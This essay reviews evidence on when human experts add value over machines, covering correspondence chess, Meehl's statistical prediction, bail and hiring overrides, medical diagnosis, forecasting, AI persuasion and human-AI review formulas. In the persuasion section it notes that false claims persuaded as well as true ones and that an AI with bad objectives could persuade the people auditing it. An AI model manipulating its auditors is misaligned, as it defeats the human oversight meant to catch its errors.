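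Draws are even more common in correspondence world championship finals. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One win followed an apparent clerical error by his opponent, and the other came against someone who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games (*Lengthy Correspondence*, The Spectator, 2022). The remaining 120 games produced one ordinary win. In the 33rd final, 126 games were draws, and the only ten wins followed the death of a player, the former champion A.S. Dronov. Ten people shared the title (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2025). The 34th was 54% complete in August 2026, and every finished game was a draw (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2026). Excluding the apparent clerical error, the forfeits and the wins that followed Dronov's death, the three finals had produced one win in roughly 300 games.

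The ICCF has had to adapt. In 2023 it adopted a new rating system, designed by Glickman, because the old Elo-based ratings had stagnated. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a trial tournament that gives unequal points for some draws. The rules committee also discussed a separate division without engines, but the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director* lists it among ideas that failed to win majority support.

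### Does a skilled human still add anything?

Edwards provides some of the best evidence that humans once added something to a chess engine's play. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he describes a game in which the line that engines rated highest left him a pawn ahead. He saw that the extra pawn was worthless because his opponent could block it permanently. He chose a different move, which led to an endgame he could win, though the win was too many moves away for the engines to find.

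Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, said in 2018 that a player who simply copies an engine can get a fairly good rating but won't reach the top (Nastasio, 2018, *Talking modern correspondence chess*). Morrow was still using a computer from 2008. He made the engine examine ideas that had not come up in its analysis or his own, and he did not always play the move it rated highest.

The draws don't refute him, because both sides in these games have a human partner and finalists have come through several qualifying rounds. If every finalist improves on the engine's play by the same amount, their contributions cancel out, and a human advantage might appear only against an engine playing alone.

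The main argument against a continuing human role is that these examples are old. Edwards himself thinks neural-network engines have changed everything in the past few years. He sees the most hope for humans in slow manoeuvring in blocked positions, where a plan may take dozens of moves. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final and spent 37 moves getting Black to advance one pawn. The next stage would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. Morrow also expected the human role to shrink, and predicted that within 25 years a cautious player with a good database and the strongest engine would in effect never lose.

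On this evidence, any remaining human advantage among the best players is probably small. Nobody seems to have measured it directly. That would take a great many games between an experienced human-engine team and the same engine alone, with equal hardware and computing time. If 95% of the games were draws and the team won all the others, it would score 52.5%, an Elo lead of only 17 points. At that draw rate, a 100-game match would produce about five decisive games, and one of two equal sides would win all five by chance about one time in sixteen. Starting from unbalanced openings, as engine tournaments do, would produce more decisive games.

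### Why the 2005 result does not transfer by itself

Writers on business and war still use freestyle chess as a model for working with AI. Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson cited it in *The Second Machine Age* as evidence that people have much to offer when they work with machines. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) applies Kasparov's law to the armed forces and argues that the military should recruit and train people who understand how its AI systems work and where they fail.

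That may be good advice, but the 2005 tournament only weakly supports it. Cramton and Stephen had several engines with different weaknesses, so a disagreement between them suggested that a position needed more analysis. An officer or doctor with a single system gets no such warning. A second system may not help much if both learned from similar data and make the same mistakes.

The engines' weaknesses were also easy to study. Anyone could run hundreds of practice games and see who won, which doctors can't do with patients. And the engines of 2005 were still close enough to human strength that a club player could add something.

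Knowledge of a machine's faults can also go out of date. Phillips-Levine and colleagues describe an F-16 system that takes over the controls to prevent a crash. Early versions sometimes pulled the aircraft up for no reason, and many pilots began switching the system off. They still distrusted the system after it had become reliable, and pilots left it on for most missions only after policy mandates and personnel turnover.

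## From statistical formulas to professional judgement

Outside games, researchers usually compare experts and machines by giving both the same cases, waiting for the outcomes and counting which were right more often.

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also practised as a therapist, gathered about twenty comparisons of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. They covered questions such as which prisoners would reoffend on parole and which students would do well. In clinical prediction, an experienced person studies the facts and forms an opinion, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them by a fixed rule. The statistical method matched or beat the experts in every study, even though many of the formulas were far from the best possible.

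Later research mostly agreed. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas clearly won in a third to almost half of the studies, depending on how they counted, and experts in 6% to 16%. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the share of studies favouring experts at no more than 5%. In the rest of the 136 studies, the two were about equally accurate, which still favours the formula because it costs almost nothing to run.

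Some psychologists thought statistical prediction rested on a mistake. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. He either will or won't, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. Meehl agreed that every case is unique. But nobody knows all the causes, and a parole board that predicts reoffending for 100 such people will be right about 80 times. To do better, it needs a reliable way to identify the 20 or so who won't reoffend.

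### Why crude formulas beat experts

Even a crude formula can predict better than professional judgement. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, looked at psychology students admitted to the University of Oregon in the 1960s, whom faculty rated a few years later. The admissions committee's scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. (That figure covers 23 students, because the committee kept changing its scale.) Dawes also added up each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college, giving all three equal weight. This total had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty ratings.

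Dawes gives the example of two applicants, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Test scores and grades are on different scales, so before adding them one converts each into standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose test scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 50, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant gets +2 for the test and −1 for grades, a total of +1. The second gets +0.6 and +1, a total of +1.6, and ranks higher. The same scores and grades always give the same total, whatever the day or time and however moving the applicant's personal statement is.

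Inconsistency makes human judgement less accurate, even when the judge weighs the evidence correctly. Suppose a professor uses exactly the right weights to rate applicants, but mood, tiredness and a weakness for striking anecdotes add random variation as large as the real spread between applicants. The correlation between the professor's ratings and later success then falls by a factor of √2, from 0.48 to 0.34.

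Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this explanation by building formulas that imitated the human judges, and then formulas with random weights. The random formulas only had to count each factor in the right direction, so that better grades always raised the prediction. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the truth.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
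|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of shapes in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The imitations beat the people they imitated in every row, which fits the idea that inconsistency made the judges less accurate. But random weights did about as well as the imitations, so the judges' own weighting added little. Exact weights rarely matter much when each one has the right sign. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

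The judges in the two grade-prediction studies were graduate students, and Dawes had often heard the objection that such studies needed better experts. He also reports a study in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers averaged 74% correct. Comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities was right for 80% of the firms, and only nine officers did better than that.

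Experts are still needed to decide which facts matter and to identify them in each case. Dawes thinks people are good at this but bad at combining the results. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and then gave an overall severity rating. The rating did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had recorded did.

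The formulas were also not very accurate in absolute terms. One dean dismissed a formula's correlation of 0.4, compared with the committee's 0.2, by saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the dean was assuming some other method could predict the rest of a student's future, when much of it might be luck. In medicine, the gap between formulas and professionals has been smaller. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to where each sets the threshold for a positive diagnosis, so the choice between them depends partly on values.

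### The broken leg

Meehl allowed one important exception. In his example, a sociologist's formula uses a professor's age, subject and introversion to give a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. If the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, the sociologist should disregard the formula.

The exception applies only to a fact that is missing from the formula, so rare that past data could hardly have put it there, and decisive enough to settle the matter almost by itself. A hunch that the professor seems tired does not qualify. In a 1989 article quoted by CogSci Summaries, a site of notes on research papers, Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accept the exception but warn that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

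Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. Ten of its errors involve a real broken leg, a decisive fact that the formula doesn't take into account, and an expert who overrides only those raises the total to 810. If the expert also sees something special in 50 ordinary cases and overrides those too, the formula was right in about 40 of them, so the overrides spoil about 40 correct predictions and fix about 10. The total drops to about 780, which is worse than the formula alone, even though the expert had real knowledge that the formula lacked.

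### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

The best-known modern comparison concerns judges deciding whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York judges were supposed to consider.

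In the study's simulation, replacing the judges' ranking of defendants with the model's could cut failures to appear by up to about 25% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could jail about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. The study calls these failures "crime", which makes the main result sound more dramatic than it is. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. Mullainathan, one of the study's authors, later said that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

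Nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, a difficulty researchers call the selective-labels problem. If judges jail people for good reasons that are not in the file, such as how they behave in the courtroom, then released defendants are safer than jailed ones with the same record, and a model trained on the released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

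The study avoids much of this problem because New York assigned cases to judges roughly at random and some judges were far more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge with a similar mix of cases releases 80, and 14 miss court. The researchers can have the model pick 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which also leaves 80 released. If 7 of those 10 had missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80. Every outcome in this comparison is on record because the model picks only from defendants whom a judge released.

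This method cannot test whether the city could safely release more people. For that, the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, and then check how well the result held up if the jailed defendants were riskier than they looked. The 42% figure therefore rests on weaker evidence than the finding that the model chooses whom to jail better than strict judges do.

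Judges might also care about outcomes other than missed court dates, so the researchers checked some obvious ones. They found that the model's rule could also reduce violent crime while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants. They then trained another model to predict the judges' decisions, much as Dawes had done with his judges. From this, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a key problem was judges treating noise as signal. No judge used the model during the study, so the simulation doesn't show how judges would have responded to its recommendations.

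### When the machine can read the whole file

Meehl's formulas used a few facts that a person had chosen and coded. A language model can read the notes themselves and find a fact the formula would miss, such as a broken leg, if somebody wrote it down. This removes part of the expert's old advantage and lets machines compete on tasks that had no formula. It also makes some contests between experts and machines harder to judge.

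Forecasts of world events can still be scored clearly, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model scored 0.101 on its continuing test, ForecastBench, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. It projected from the trend that the two would be level in late 2026. All the leading AI companies have since released much stronger models, so any remaining human lead is probably small.

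In medicine, the right diagnosis is often known, but someone still has to decide whether a written answer matches it. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing their origin. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it, which shows better written reasoning by the standards of other doctors.

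A 2025 study by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested something closer to real diagnosis. They turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or the system starts with a short description and must ask questions and order tests. The best version of their system reached the published diagnosis in 85.5% of cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they were generalists, could not look anything up, and faced cases from a journal that tends to choose unusual ones. Another language model graded the answers.

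Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two senior doctors, using records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Other doctors graded the diagnoses blind. The model did at least as well as the two doctors at each stage, and its lead was largest at triage, when there was least information. These are strong results from models that are now well out of date, but none of the three studies measured whether patients ended up healthier.

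### Persuading people

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used this method in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm shifted opinions 5.9 points less than the AI. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in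 their old conversations. After this practice, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to human speed and length, which left it tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Most of the advantage seems to come from the number of checkable factual claims it made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limits. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people were poor at telling them apart.

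*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reported an earlier pair of experiments, which found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. The later study therefore measured behaviour too, by offering participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

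Among people the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

Machines clearly win on this well-defined measure, but being persuasive is not the same as being right, and persuasiveness could be a problem when humans review an AI's work. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI with bad objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

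### Choosing which experiment to run

AI research offers an unusually direct test of professional judgement, because an experiment either improves the result or does not. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from programming skill, the study had the same AI coding agent run everyone's experiments, so the person or model under test only proposed them and interpreted the results. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one high-end chip.

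Researchers recruited 24 experts with experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and took the best human attempt on each task as the standard. They then asked how much chip time a model needed to match it. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, so a result that took the expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied widely between tasks. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

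Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result has doubled about every 15 months. Models have become quick at matching an expert's final result, but their progress beyond it is slower.

The tasks suited machines partly because each came with a fast and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two older models fell by roughly half. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of that drop, and the experts never tried the tasks with the scoring method hidden, so their efficiency might have fallen too.

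The models also had weaknesses. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a truly new component, though none of the experts' submissions did either. TasteVal gives everyone the problem, so it does not test whether a model can pick one worth solving.

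*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something nearer to that skill and got the opposite result. It asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement between humans. But the only standard here is the researchers' opinion, so a model that disagrees with them might have worse judgement, or might have picked a good idea that they undervalued. Finding out which would require carrying out the proposals.

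### The uneven record inside OpenAI

AI agents perform less consistently on real assignments than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

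Part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers chose to give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). This choice could make the improvement look larger than it is if people learned which jobs the agents do well, or smaller if they started giving them harder ones.

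Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures like these expose a fault in the benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks because a computer can mark them. The argument has some merit, since Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made their tasks easy to check and acknowledge that this may make the models look better than they are. But the two sets of results also measure different things. TasteVal compares a model with an expert on the same problem. OpenAI measures how often an agent finishes a job unaided, without giving a human success rate for comparison, and an agent that fails at most jobs of some kind could still be useful.

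In a small survey of OpenAI researchers reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. They still credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models, although some who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said they had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last.

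For now, the agents' work needs checking. TechRadar notes that seemingly finished assignments can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

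## When a human override improves the outcome

A reviewer improves on a machine only by fixing more errors than they introduce. The more accurate the machine is, the better the reviewer has to be.

Let a be the machine's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. The reviewer overrides a share h of the wrong recommendations (the catch rate) and a share f of the right ones (the false override rate). The reviewer's replacement for a wrong recommendation may also be wrong, so let r be the chance that it is right.

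A final decision can be right in two ways. Either the machine was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in a(1 − f) of cases, or the machine was wrong and the reviewer caught the error and fixed it, which happens in (1 − a)hr. Therefore

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)hr

This is higher than a only if

(1 − a)hr > af

so the errors fixed must outnumber the good recommendations spoiled. Take a reviewer who catches half of the machine's errors (h = 0.5) and wrongly overrides one good recommendation in ten (f = 0.1). If the question is yes-or-no, reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one, so r = 1.

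| Machine's accuracy | Right and left alone | Wrong but fixed | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 15% | 78% |
| 90% | 81% | 5% | 86% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 0.5% | 89.6% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but raises accuracy by eight points with the weakest machine and lowers it by more than nine with the strongest. The reviewer breaks even when the machine's accuracy is hr/(hr + f), which here is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If there are several possible answers, such as which of five drugs to prescribe, r will be below 1, and at r = 0.6 the break-even point drops to 75%. When a machine is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half its errors and always fixes them improves the outcome only if they spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its good recommendations.

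Both h and f change with the machine. A better machine may make only errors that people also miss, which lowers h, while a reviewer who knows the machine is good may interfere less, which lowers f. Catch rates also tend to fall as people get used to a reliable system. Figures from last year's software are therefore weak evidence of whether review helps with this year's.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still improve the outcome by overriding it selectively. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the machine is right 90% of the time. If the doctor always insists on their own answer, accuracy falls to 80%. If the doctor overrides only when almost certain, they might correct only 30% of the machine's errors (h = 0.3) but overturn just 1% of its correct answers (f = 0.01), which raises accuracy to 92.1%. Meehl's broken-leg case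 is an override of this kind.

When h equals f, approval carries no information, and overriding a good machine at random makes its results worse. If someone reverses one in twenty yes-or-no recommendations at random, accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, the same result as with the reviewer in the table.

That reviewer's opinion is still useful. With the 90% accurate machine, 94% of the recommendations they approve are right, compared with 64% of those they override. An organisation could therefore treat an objection as a reason to check the recommendation again rather than as the final decision.

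### Rare and costly errors

So far every error has counted the same. If an error by the machine does harm L and a spoiled good recommendation does harm C, review reduces total harm when

(1 − a)hrL > afC

For the 90% machine and the reviewer in the table, this holds if L is more than 1.8 times C. But a machine makes many kinds of errors, and a reviewer may be much better at catching some than others.

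Suppose software writes 10,000 prescriptions and gets 100 wrong. Ninety of the errors are minor and cause 1 unit of harm each, while ten are dangerous and cause 200 units each. A pharmacist fixes eight of the dangerous errors and none of the minor ones, but also wrongly changes 2% of the good prescriptions, and each of those changes causes 1 unit of harm.

| | Software alone | With the pharmacist |
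|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 90 | 90 |
| Dangerous errors | 10 | 2 |
| Good prescriptions spoiled | 0 | 198 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 97.1% |
| Total harm | 2,090 | 688 |

The pharmacist nearly triples the number of errors but cuts the harm by two-thirds. In their review of human-AI experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people may belong in the process if they reduce the number of rare but very serious mistakes, even where AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

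Defenders of human oversight often use this argument, and it is a good one if the reviewer catches the dangerous errors. If the pharmacist caught only one of the ten, total harm would be 2,088, almost exactly what it was without a pharmacist. An organisation with ten such errors a year could take a long time to find out whether its reviewer catches most of them or few.

### What happened in 106 experiments

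The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the broadest test of whether people and machines together beat either alone. The researchers screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments. Each experiment had to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Many experiments tested several conditions, so the papers yielded 370 comparisons.

Each comparison used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, the human-AI combinations did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever partner was better alone by 0.23 (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39).

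The average combines two opposite effects. Pairing a person with an AI produced better results than either alone when the person was the better of the two (g = +0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments shows the split especially clearly because the task varied while the design, participant pool and AI accuracy stayed the same.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
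|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people working with the AI were right 17 percentage points more often than the AI alone. The AI was wrong 27% of the time, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. In the hotel review task, people working alone did barely better than chance, and when they worked with the AI they changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That skill matters because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

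The type of task mattered too. Human-machine combinations did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between set options (g = −0.27). They did somewhat better on open-ended work such as writing (g = +0.19), but this gain could be due to chance, since there were only 34 comparisons.

The −0.23 may not apply directly to a hospital or a court. Results varied enormously between experiments. Many participants were online workers with no special training, and almost none of the experiments divided the work in advance according to whether the human or the machine was better at each part. Using the better of two noisy averages as the benchmark also biases the comparison slightly against the combination. The review may also have been out of date when it appeared, because the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

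Newer evidence restores the original finding. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a set of AI agents that search for new experiments on generative AI, decide which qualify and extract the numbers. By late October 2026, the agents had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces that gap to 0.20.

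The agents could have misread some papers, although a second agent, built on another company's model, rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes. A bigger limitation is that the experiments had to come from peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many tested models weaker than today's. The formula suggests that stronger models would make it harder for a person to improve the outcome, unless people also get better at choosing when to override.

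### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Laboratory participants have little at stake and little experience, so professionals might do better in their own jobs. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

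A lenient judge will release more people than the algorithm recommends, and more of them will miss court or get arrested. That could reflect the judge's values rather than poor prediction, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 85% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or get arrested. If the rate would have been 16% among the 85% the algorithm rated lowest-risk, the judge's overrides raised it by two percentage points, and leniency doesn't explain the difference.

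Some of the algorithm's 85% were in jail, so the selective-labels problem arises here too. As in the New York study, the researchers relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Among defendants below a given risk score, they measured how misconduct varied with the share each judge released, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released all of them.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% overrode it no better than a coin flip would have. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, so the judges probably weren't just worried about a different kind of misconduct.

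The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seem to differ from their colleagues in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode it about as often, and for defendants with similar records. They had similar experience and politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to jail other defendants whose records suggested low risk.

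Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify which judges were good. Even with more than three years of cases, most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise. That makes it hard to let only the good judges override the algorithm, so a court might do better to teach all its judges which facts are worth considering.

The setting may also have put the judges at a disadvantage. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions to the defendant. A judge with half an hour might gather more information that the algorithm lacks, but would also have more time to form irrelevant impressions.

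### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern at 15 companies hiring for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The companies had trouble keeping staff, and the median worker left after 99 days. The companies then introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and workers hired after that stayed about 25% longer.

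Recruiters saw each applicant's rating (green, yellow or red, from best to worst) but could ignore it. The study counts an exception whenever a recruiter hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went unhired. Recruiters made an average of 22% of the exceptions open to them. Those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with jobs about 6% shorter, even when recruiters at the same location chose from similar applicants. If recruiters made exceptions because they had learned something useful in an interview, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

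A recruiter might have had unusually weak green applicants that month. To check, the researchers looked at applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month. Compared with the reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4%, which could be due to chance.

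The companies had output figures for about a quarter of the workers, and there was no sign in these figures that exceptions improved productivity. They therefore don't support the idea that the recruiters may have been choosing people who would work faster, even if they didn't stay.

The evidence is weaker than it would be from an experiment that barred some recruiters from making exceptions. The researchers could not see job offers, so they could not tell whether a recruiter preferred a yellow applicant or hired one only after every green applicant had declined. The result also held in groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where recruiters should run out of willing greens less often. The jobs were simple and involved no teamwork, and the recruiters did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's judgement could be worth more in skilled work.

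### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good machine

Radiologists have information that an image-reading program may lack, such as the patient's symptoms and test results. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how much this information helps. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability that a disease was present, or both.

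The researchers judged each reading against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who had seen the clinical history. This is a sensible standard, though all five could be wrong. By this measure, the 2019 AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Seeing the clinical history moved the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. When they saw the AI's prediction, their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve on average. The prediction helped them when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but this gain was offset by the harm it did when the AI was unsure.

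Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and they treated the two as independent evidence when both came partly from the same image.

The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then flags the patient, and its flags are also four times as common in patients with the disease. If the flag is based on independent evidence, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI was reacting to the same shadow, the probability is still 31%, and a radiologist who takes it to be 64% may treat a patient who is probably healthy.

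Human overrides can improve the outcome more when the person's errors are independent of the machine's. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10% of cases and the person in 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 2% of cases, so someone who always knew which of them to believe could be right 98% of the time. If the person is wrong in every case where the machine is wrong, no method of choosing between them can be right more than 90% of the time.

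Independence makes a gain possible but does not guarantee it. In this example the two disagree on 26 of every 100 yes-or-no cases, and the machine is right in 18 of them. The person needs some way to recognise the other eight, which for radiologists might be the clinical history. The best statistical combination of the radiologists' readings and the AI's predictions was more accurate than either alone, but the radiologists did not achieve this gain by themselves.

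Showing people a recommendation first can also make their errors less independent of the machine's. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows one can point to it if the defendant reoffends. A hospital or court that wants an independent opinion could ask for it before showing the machine's, though this would take more of the reviewer's time.

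### Do explanations help?

If reviewers can't tell when the machine is wrong, one remedy is to have it explain its recommendations. An explanation is useful if it helps people reject wrong recommendations or accept right ones. But a fluent argument for a wrong recommendation can persuade a reviewer to drop a justified objection, so explanations can reduce how often reviewers catch errors as well as how often they override correct recommendations. In the persuasion experiments, false claims changed people's minds about as well as true ones.

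The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from explanations, or from showing how confident the AI was, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers spend less time on both. But in their 2026 update, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave an explanation. This result was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. It also doesn't show that explanations help people outperform the AI.

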